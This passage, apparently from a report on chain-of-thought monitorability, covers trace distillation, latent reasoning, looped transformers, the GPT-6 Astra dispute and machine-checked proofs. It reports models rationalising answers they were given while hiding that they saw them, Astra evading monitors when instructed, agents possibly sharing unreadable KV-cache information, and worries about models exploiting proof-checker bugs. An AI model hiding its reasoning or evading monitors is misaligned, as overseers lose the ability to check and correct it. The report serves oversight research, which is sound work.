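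The steps written in the training traces don't describe how the trained network multiplies. For 12 × 34, the traces add 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The network works column by column: 2 × 4 = 8 for the units, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 for the tens, and 1 × 3 plus the carried 1 for the hundreds. Both methods give 408.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a simplified transformer can learn a task called parity in this way. The model must multiply a hidden selection of inputs, each either 1 or −1. If the selection has 16 inputs, the model can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in four rounds. Each layer can handle one round, and training can remove the written steps in four stages instead of 15. The result depends on doing many steps in parallel, so it doesn't extend to long serial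 calculations.

### When distillation pays for itself

Distillation has a one-time cost, which includes generating examples, training and testing. It pays once

number of queries > one-time cost / (cost per query before − cost per query after)

This example uses token and example counts from Yu and colleagues' judging task, with hypothetical prices. If output costs $10 per million tokens and input costs stay the same, distillation saves about 2.11 cents per query by cutting the output from 2,118 tokens to 4. The teacher judged 19,672 examples twice each to produce the training data, which would cost about $830. If training, testing and staff time bring the total to $5,000, the company breaks even after about 237,000 queries.

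A service with 10,000 queries a second would reach that number in 24 seconds, while one with 1,000 a day would need almost eight months. The slower service might never reach it, because if the cost of the original method fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for fixed benchmark scores, the saving would shrink too and never total more than about $3,000.

If the distilled model gets one more query in a hundred wrong and each mistake costs $1, the saving falls to 1.11 cents per query and the break-even point rises to about 449,000 queries. With more than about two extra mistakes per hundred queries, distillation never recovers its cost. TokenSkip saves much less per query but is cheaper to set up. The 132 tokens it saved on each grade-school problem are worth 0.13 cents at the same price, so a one-time cost of $100 would take about 76,000 queries to recover.

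### Asking for an explanation afterwards

A company that has removed the trace can still have the model explain individual answers when users ask. If users want explanations for 1% of answers, the company avoids nearly all of the cost. But the model writes each explanation with the answer already in its context, so it can just write an argument that leads to that answer. It may still have access to stored internal states from the original calculation, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for reporting them accurately.

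Models can write convincing reasoning for an answer they have already been given. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model a question and its answer and asks for a private monologue that reaches that answer. The prompt tells the model to sound as if it were solving the problem for the first time and never to reveal that it had seen the answer. A natural-sounding explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a model got its result.

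Explanations written with the answer in view can also contain worse reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500 when the teacher had seen the answer before writing their training traces, mostly because some of those traces stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured how useful the traces were for training, not whether they were faithful.

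Careful reading catches only some of these cases. *CoTranslator* (2026) provides a checklist for finding them, which includes whether the trace mentions the reference answer or uses it to take a shortcut. An explanation without such obvious signs would pass, even if it had nothing to do with the original calculation.

Deng and colleagues suggest training a model to work both with and without a trace, so that users can choose. But if someone gets a direct answer and then requests a trace, the trace comes from a second run, which may reach the same answer in a different way. In the multiplication example, the trace might correctly add 48 and 360 even though the first run had worked by columns.

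Explanations written after the fact are useful for checking whether an answer is right, since a valid proof is valid however the model found it. They are much less useful for finding out whether a patient's sex or a colleague's opinion influenced a diagnosis. An auditor could test for that influence by changing the suspected factor and seeing whether the answer changes. Such tests are cheap when the model answers directly. With a 500-token prompt and input tokens priced at a fifth of output tokens, about 20 four-token answers cost as much as one 2,118-token trace.

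### Auditing the teacher instead

An auditor could also read the traces behind the training data if the developer kept them, which Yu and colleagues did not. This would only need to be done once, and examples in which the teacher cheated or relied on a prejudice could be removed. Whether the traces help explain the student's later decisions depends on what the student inherits from the teacher.

Students that learn from full traces seem to inherit some of the teacher's reasoning. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), after a 3-billion-parameter model learned from a 7-billion-parameter model's traces, the sentences it attended to matched the larger model's more closely. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a modest effect on grade-school problems, where one small student's reasoning was 47.3% similar to its teacher's after ordinary training and 51.4%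 after distillation. The study concludes that distillation does not necessarily preserve how the teacher makes decisions.

The student also retains some behavior from before distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a way to distinguish this from behavior learned from the teacher, by comparing how probable each sentence in the distilled model's output is under the teacher and under the student before distillation. An auditor could use this to find the parts of a trace least likely to have been learned from the teacher's traces.

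The case for auditing the teacher is much weaker when the student learns from direct answers. Suppose a teacher rejects loan applications because of high debt, and its traces show this. If most applicants with high debt in the training data live in the same few districts, a student could learn to reject people by address. It would match nearly all of the teacher's answers, and an audit of the teacher's traces would find nothing wrong.

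Yu and colleagues' results show that a student can differ from its teacher even in its answers. On the letter task, the student was right 98% of the time and the teacher 44.5%. In the judging task, the teacher changed its verdict in 30.4% of cases when the two responses swapped places, while the student did so in only 12.2%. The student did better on both tasks, but no one could have predicted this from the teacher's traces.

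Differences can also be harmful. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found stereotyping in 10.5% of distilled models' responses to harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-trained models. It suggests that distillation can pass on a teacher's biases or amplify them. An auditor would need to test the student as well as read the teacher's traces to know which had happened.

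## Reasoning in hidden states instead of text

A model trained to answer directly has to reason within the forward passes it would have made anyway, which don't provide enough computation for long calculations. Some researchers have instead let models compute more between readable tokens, either by feeding the network's internal numbers back to it in place of a token or by running some of the layers several times for each token. Both approaches are forms of latent reasoning.

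### Feeding a hidden state back

At the end of a forward pass, the model has a list of numbers for the latest position, called a hidden state. Only the resulting token is fed into the next pass, which loses much of the information. GPT-2, a small model common in these experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token can convey at most about 16 bits. Its hidden state has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. That is far more than a token can convey, though the network probably can't use most of it.

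Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed this bottleneck in Coconut, a method they introduced in their 2024 paper *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the hidden phase.
2. It runs a forward pass. Instead of picking a token, the software feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input.
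3. This repeats a fixed number of times.
4. A second marker closes the hidden phase, and the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

Each hidden step uses about as much compute and memory as a written token, because it takes a full pass through the model and adds an entry to the KV cache. The method therefore saves money only if the model needs fewer steps. Training resembles the stepwise internalization described in the previous section, except that hidden steps replace the deleted text. The table shows results for GPT-2 on grade-school mathematics and on logic puzzles that require finding a route through a network of made-up categories. The step counts are averages that include both hidden steps and written tokens.

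| Method | Mathematics | Steps | Logic puzzles | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written trace | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% | 2.2 | 98.2% | 8.2 |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

Coconut used a third of the steps on mathematics but scored almost nine points lower. It did very well on the puzzles, though stepwise internalization did slightly better without any hidden steps.

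A hidden state can hold several possibilities at once. One problem asks how far someone runs in a week by doing three 60-metre sprints three times. When Hao and colleagues converted the first hidden state into token probabilities, both 180 (3 × 60) and 9 (3 × 3) ranked highly. These are intermediate results from two different routes to the answer, and a written trace would normally follow only one.

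CODI, a 2025 method by Shen, Yan and colleagues, came closer to matching written reasoning. The same model learns each problem in two ways, once with a written trace and once with a few hidden steps. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

loss = loss on the written trace and answer + loss on the answer after hidden steps + distance between the two internal states just before the answer

The last term in the training loss pushes the hidden steps to produce the same network state as the written trace would. With this training, GPT-2 solved 43.7% of the grade-school problems, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning, and used about a third as many steps. With a larger Llama model, hidden reasoning scored several points lower than written reasoning.

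These methods are awkward to train. When a training example is text, the model can process all its tokens in parallel because they are already known. Each hidden step takes its input from the previous pass, so the passes must run in sequence, and six hidden steps need seven passes. Developers also have no human examples of hidden states for a model to imitate, whereas they have vast amounts of human writing.

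### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, still writes a token after every pass but does more work before each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues described a well-known example in their 2025 paper *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. The model has 3.5 billion parameters in three groups of layers:

1. Two layers turn the input into hidden states.
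2. Four layers process those states repeatedly. On every repetition, they also receive the original input again, which keeps the calculation from drifting.
3. Two layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. Users can choose the number of repetitions when running the model, much like an effort setting.

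The developer of the earlier example model, which has 64 layers and 32 billion parameters, could train a version that runs the middle 32 layers three times. Each token would then pass through 32 + 96 = 128 layers, doubling the computation per token. The table compares the computation this version uses with that of a Coconut-style version of the original model. The shorter lengths are assumptions, and the totals leave out the prompt and the answer.

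| Design | Tokens or hidden steps | Operations (quadrillions) | KV cache | Layers run one after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written trace | 20,000 | 1.70 | 5.2 GB | 1,280,000 |
| Hidden states fed back | 5,000 | 0.35 | 1.3 GB | 320,000 |
| Looped, same length | 20,000 | 3.40 | 10.5 GB | 2,560,000 |
| Looped, half the length | 10,000 | 1.49 | 5.2 GB | 1,280,000 |
| Looped, a quarter of the length | 5,000 | 0.69 | 2.6 GB | 640,000 |

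Looping doubles the operations, memory and waiting time for a trace of the same length. The looped model has to shorten the trace by 44%, to about 11,200 tokens, before it saves any operations, and by half before it saves memory or time. The memory figures assume that every repetition stores its own keys and values, though some designs share them between repetitions. The weights take up no extra space, but the chip has to read the repeated weights from memory again each time.

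Compared with this written trace, the looped model can therefore save money only by removing text that an overseer could have read. It could also save money by replacing a larger model. An ordinary 128-layer model with 64 billion parameters would do the same amount of arithmetic per token but need twice the memory for its weights. If the looped model performed as well, it would be cheaper to host even if both wrote equally long traces. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. But the looped model has fewer parameters for storing facts, so it may not match the larger one on everything.

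### What extra depth can replace

The theorists Merrill and Sabharwal worked out which problems written steps make solvable in their 2023 paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input:

- **No written steps.** A transformer can solve only problems that it can split into parts and work on in parallel, with a fixed number of rounds.
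- **A number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.** This adds very little.
- **As many steps as the input has tokens, give or take a constant factor.** The transformer can follow a changing state through the whole input. For example, it can find a ball under one of five cups after any number of swaps.
- **A number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the length.** The transformer can solve exactly those problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most practical algorithms.

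*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) showed that looping can replace many of those written steps. A looped transformer can follow the cups and also work out whether a path connects two points in a network, if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do either for inputs of every length, unless some widely believed conjectures are false.

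The network needs fewer steps because it combines swaps in pairs, round after round, as in the parity task that Huang and colleagues studied. It can combine 1,024 (2¹⁰) swaps in ten rounds, while a written trace that records the ball's position after each swap needs about 1,024 steps.

Some calculations don't have this shortcut because each step depends on the result of the one before. For those, looping adds only one step per extra layer. The theorems also concern what a network could do with the right parameters, and training may never produce those parameters.

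### Measuring how much can stay hidden

Google DeepMind has proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the largest number of operations a model can carry out in sequence, each needing the previous result, before anything readable appears. A full calculation includes the operations inside every layer, but counting layers is enough to compare the designs in the table.

The ordinary model has a depth of 64. A longer prompt doesn't increase this, because a result from layer 10 can only feed into layer 11 or higher, even at later tokens. The looped version has a depth of 128. The Coconut-style version with 5,000 hidden steps has a depth of 320,000, because every hidden state goes back to the first layer without becoming text. A fixed number of loops multiplies the depth by a constant, while feeding hidden states back increases it with every hidden step.

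A low figure doesn't guarantee a useful trace, because the measure treats whatever the model writes as informative. It is also of little use for assessing several agents working together. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that agents might exchange information nobody can read by sharing parts of their KV caches, which would increase depth only slightly.

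### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication *The Information* cited an anonymous source in reporting that the company had used recurrent depth in the model. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that only part of the architecture uses the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny the report. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (Hashim) and promised to share more about the architecture later.

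If this is right, Astra is nothing like the Coconut-style model above, because GPT-4 could do little in one step, and a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But the figure compares Astra with a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Merrill and Sabharwal's results also suggest that doubling the depth can matter a great deal for some problems. If working in pairs lets a network follow 32 swaps in one pass, twice the depth would let it follow about 32 × 32 = 1,024. The same doubling would extend a strictly serial calculation only from 32 steps to 64.

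The system card released with Astra confirmed part of the worry. It reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra had also become much better at following instructions about how to write its traces. For traces of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of the system card. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

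The critics worried mainly about what might follow Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that the danger remained even if OpenAI went no further. Kahn describes a fear that other companies will copy the technique and extend it until no readable steps remain. Each company could save money by adding slightly more hidden computation than its rivals, without ever having to decide to give up monitoring altogether. Some researchers therefore want a norm against even small steps in this direction.

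Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning. Raschka argues that stronger models simply need less scratch work, as a good mathematician writes fewer lines than a beginner. Results from models not suspected of looping support this. In the puzzle tests described earlier, for example, GPT-5 was the most accurate model and used the fewest tokens.

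Raschka's argument is a good answer to the suspicion that Astra is concealing something. It doesn't help an overseer much, because the overseer can't read a missing step, whatever the reason it's missing. It also doesn't refute the critics' prediction about other companies. If stronger models already write less, a company that adds loops may find it harder to notice, or easier to deny, that the loops have made things worse.

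Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of Astra's change came from looping. Tomek Korbak, who worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitorability, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture as the cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too big for a jump in intelligence to explain. Its best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested how long a mathematics problem models could solve without a reasoning trace, measured by the time a person would take. Astra solved problems of about 30 minutes, while the reviewer would have expected five to nine minutes from its general ability. However, AISI had little time for testing, and it warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. A proper test would need two versions of the model that differ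 only in the number of loops.

### Why traces may shrink without a new design

Pachocki also predicted that monitoring could get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Three days after the release, he wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on traces was already diminishing, and he gave three reasons. First, models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

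Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. Researchers measure how well a model does this by its perplexity on text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−average log P(next token))

A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the typical probability (the geometric mean) is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4.

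A model must do some reasoning in its hidden states to predict text well. Suppose a document gives a room's dimensions as 12 by 34 metres and then its area as 408 square metres, without showing the multiplication. A model that assigns a high probability to "408" must calculate or recall it within one forward pass. Human writing has many such gaps, and getting better at filling them also improves a model's no-CoT capability, which is what it can do without a written reasoning trace.

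OpenAI tested this connection in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 10, 2026). The study examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect a model's no-CoT capability and its control over its traces. Pretrained models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a trace, as did models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its traces. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

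The increase in control reverses an earlier result. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that control fell as models underwent more training after pretraining, and judged control unlikely to be a major risk at the time. Eight months later, the same kind of training was among the possible causes of the increase. A company that relies on traces would therefore need to repeat these tests for every new model.

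draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT capability are strongly correlated, and asks all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation across successive models is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since newer models differ in many ways at once. The mechanism is plausible enough, though, that it would be surprising if there were no causal link.

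OpenAI's perplexity figures may explain why the problem became visible only in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later training and from the shift to reasoning models, which solved harder problems largely by writing more. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. While perplexity was flat, a monitor could read much of what made each model better than the last, but more of the recent improvement happens inside the forward pass. Mowshowitz also discusses weaknesses in the data. OpenAI had little unseen text to test on, it changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact.

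Training can increase how much reasoning a network does in one pass without adding layers. The network can learn to make better use of its existing layers, to recall a result instead of calculating it, or to do in parallel what people do in sequence. The small model that learned to multiply by columns, described in the previous section, is an example. Suppose a problem takes 60 dependent steps. A model that can do 3 steps in each pass has to write at least 19 intermediate results in its text, while one that can do 12 needs to write only 4. On a ten-step problem, the weaker model would still have to write intermediate results, but the stronger one could reach the answer without writing any.

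A length penalty adds to the effect, because a stronger model needs less of its written reasoning. Opaque serial depth still sets a limit, because pretraining cannot fit more dependent steps into a forward pass than the layers allow. Ordinary progress moves models towards that limit, while looping raises it, so the architecture matters even if OpenAI is right that looping had little effect on Astra.

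The trend seems to extend beyond OpenAI's own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results from testing frontier models before release. AISI had warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. By December, it found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

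### Reporting what the architecture allows

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, but they left it to the developers to do so. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, published a more specific proposal a week after Astra's release. It asks companies to do three things:

1. Report the opaque serial depth of their models, and have outsiders verify it.
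2. Share evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, for example every six months, and let outside experts review the unredacted results and run their own tests.
3. Publish a policy that explains which designs they consider risky, what evidence would persuade them that such a design is safe, and how they would trade performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only for research. Redwood Research reasons that a company can drop a bad design more cheaply before investing much in it.

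Companies guard their architectures closely, so the proposal is designed to reveal as little as possible. A company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated the same way. The verifier might not need to see the design and could rely on employee interviews and a whistleblower channel instead. Pachocki's statement about GPT-4 has roughly this form, but it lacks a published method and an outside check. Redwood Research admits that companies would still have to share some intellectual property, but considers this worthwhile.

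Measuring depth alone would miss changes that come from better pretraining, since two models with the same number of layers can differ greatly in what they can do without a trace. The proposal therefore also compares gains in no-CoT capability with gains in overall capability. If past models gained 5 points without a trace for every 10 points overall, and a new design gains 9 for every 10, an unusually large share of its improvement is hidden. A developer can't easily attribute that to ordinary progress, so this measure is more useful than depth for settling disputes like the one over Astra.

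*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that AI developers disclose four indicators: how natural the reasoning traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the traces improve detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

Reporting costs little compared with training a frontier model. Rejecting a cheaper design because of the reports would cost a company more, but the proposal doesn't require that. A company willing to accept worse monitoring could publish a policy saying so and follow it.

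### Designs that push reasoning into text

A developer could also try to move reasoning out of the hidden layers and into the trace. The simplest way is to use a small model that reasons for longer, as in OpenAI's experiments on the monitorability tax. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that training a small model to match a large one could also take far more computation than training the large one, because reinforcement learning yields less improvement per unit of computation than pretraining does. The post suggests that some work, such as recalling facts, is much more efficient inside a forward pass than in writing.

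One proposal is an early-exit design, in which a model uses all its layers only for tokens that need them. After every fifth layer, a small added component estimates whether the model could already choose the next token. If so, the model can stop there and write it. On easy tokens, an ordinary model may use its spare layers to prepare invisibly for later ones. The early-exit design removes those spare layers in the hope that the model will have to write its plans down.

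In the first of two training stages, the model learns to imitate its original full-depth version and to exit at layers where the prediction has almost settled. In the second, reinforcement learning is meant to reward it for exiting even earlier. Only the first stage had produced full results, on a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers had it solve 50 grade-school problems at several settings that made it exit more or less readily, and GPT-5 graded the coherence of the output out of ten. The last column is a simple calculation of how much longer a trace could get before the model ran more layers in total than the original.

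| Eagerness to exit | Tokens that exit early | Layers saved | Coherence | Growth in length at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 | – |
| Low | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 | 6.8% |
| High | 49% | 8.1% | 5.5 | 8.8% |
| Very high | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 | 28.9% |

The post describes a hoped-for "negative alignment tax", in which the same change makes a model cheaper to run and easier to monitor. These figures leave little margin for that. At the moderate setting, the saving disappears if the trace grows by 7%, and the design is meant to make the model write more. The saving would also be smaller on a busy server. If 73 users share a machine and each token has a 47% chance of exiting early, some tokens will need the deeper layers on almost every pass, so the chip still has to read those layers' weights. Exiting early would save some reading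 of the KV cache and some arithmetic, though the chip's arithmetic units are often idle during decode anyway.

The experiments measured coherence, not monitorability, so the gain for oversight is still a hypothesis. Most early exits came between layers 20 and 25, and any token could still use all 28, so the longest possible hidden calculation was no shorter than before. The researchers also acknowledge that a model under pressure to exit early might write filler that looks like reasoning when its early layers have already determined the answer. They plan to test this by replacing parts of the trace to see whether the answer changes.

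## Programs and proofs as reasoning that a machine can check

Prose can look like reasoning without affecting the answer. A model can rule this out for part of its work by writing a program for a computer to run, because the answer then comes from the program. It can also write a formal proof, which a computer checks step by step. Both formats move work from the model to ordinary software, which uses much less compute.

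### Letting an interpreter do the arithmetic

In program-aided reasoning, which Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *PAL*, the model reads a problem in English and writes a program instead of a worked solution. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, computes the answer. Suppose a gardener has 10 strawberry plants. Each year the number doubles, and the gardener then gives 3 away. How many are left after four years? A prose trace might read:

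- Year 1: 10 × 2 = 20, 20 − 3 = 17.
- Year 2: 17 × 2 = 34, 34 − 3 = 31.
- Year 3: 31 × 2 = 62, 62 − 3 = 59.
- Year 4: 59 × 2 = 118, 118 − 3 = 115.

A program for the same problem is:

```
plants = 10
for year in range(4):
    plants = 2 * plants - 3
print(plants)
```

The table counts every word, number and punctuation mark as one token, which is only roughly how real models divide text.

| | Prose | Program |
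|---|---|---|
| Tokens for 1 year | 15 | 22 |
| Tokens for 4 years | 60 | 22 |
| Tokens for 20 years | 300 | 22 |
| Who does the arithmetic | The model | The interpreter |
| What a reader has to check | Every line | Whether the program fits the question |

The program saves tokens only when the calculation repeats. Running it takes almost no compute. The interpreter does eight multiplications and subtractions for the four-year problem, while the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example needs about 64 billion operations to write one token.

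A reader can trust the arithmetic but still has to check the translation from English. If the model had written `2 * (plants - 3)`, the gardener would give plants away before the doubling, and the program would print 70 without reporting an error. An interpreter would also have accepted the line in the first section that added manatees to ilea.

Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a 2023 method by Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, makes the translation easier to follow by mixing English sub-questions with the code. The name refers to the step from code to answer, which is faithful because a solver computes the answer from the code. Readers remain as uncertain about why the model wrote that code as they would be with any other trace.

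Program-aided reasoning with OpenAI's Codex scored 15 percentage points higher on grade-school math problems than prose reasoning with Google's much larger PaLM-540B. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, since OpenAI had trained Codex specifically on code. Gao and colleagues wanted to prevent the arithmetic errors that models made even after breaking a problem down correctly. Current models make fewer of these errors, so the accuracy gain on such easy problems is probably smaller now.

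### Finding a proof and checking it

A formal proof can establish much more than the result of a sum. Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, to check every proof. The kernel rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

Checking an answer usually takes far less work than finding one. Confirming that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, the first 22 of which fail. Someone looking for a long proof has to choose like this at every step, but the checker only has to follow the choices that worked.

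Finding proofs used to take so much work that most software was built without formal methods. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers proved correct. They spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. Langley expects language models to take over much of this work. Once the theorem is stated correctly, it mostly doesn't matter if the model's proof is ugly.

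The checker itself has to be sound. In 2026, AI systems became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause a mistake, so another checker runs the same method in a different programming language. Con-leche is also fast enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

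### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files totaling about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. No paper accompanied it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

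Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or about 3.5 thread-hours, to check the proof. An older checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, or about 37 thread-hours. At an assumed price of 5 cents per thread-hour, the con-leche run would cost 17 cents, less than a quarter of the price of one 20,000-token trace from Claude Fable 5.2. These times exclude compiling the files into a form that the checkers can read, which took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to a Chinese news report by Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

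Finding the proof cost far more. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for months. Writing out the 17 million lines once would cost $13,600 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, assuming 20 tokens per line and excluding failed attempts.

Volunteers soon tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8% of it, and that the trimmed version never compiled. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version they had rewritten with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and rests on the same three standard axioms. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

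Sernau's team could safely shorten a proof by more than 99% in five days because kernels could check the result. People decide in advance that a formal proof's statement and axioms must stay the same. If the team had cut a step that the argument needed, the kernels would have rejected the file. No program can tell whether a sentence deleted from a prose trace mattered.

A developer could use the same safeguard in training:

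reward = (1 if the checker accepts the proof, otherwise 0) − c × length

Here c is a small penalty per token. A model can't gain by dropping a necessary step, because it would lose the full reward of 1. But the model must not be able to alter the statement, or it could prove an easier one.

The checker ensures that the proof is valid but doesn't make it readable. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so human readers still need extra text. Even that edition may not be enough for them to understand the ideas. Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove.

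### Errors in translation

A proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. An attempt to state it in Lean might read, in ordinary notation:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

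Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, and only someone who knew its intended meaning would see the mistake.

This human check can be short or very long. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people had already added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. The statement takes only a couple of lines on top of the library's definitions. For the Hodge conjecture, the statement alone needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and Xena counts about 38 such cases, though OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main theorem in them.

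A prose argument may also not match the Lean proof that an overseer reads next to it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra wrote a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, although the original argument was wrong.

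Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five and reaches its result by a different calculation. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they agree that the Lean code proves the theorem, but the code doesn't verify the paper's own argument. If a model attached a Lean proof to its reasoning trace, an overseer could likewise trust the conclusion without knowing whether the trace was sound.

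### The price of training for checkable prose

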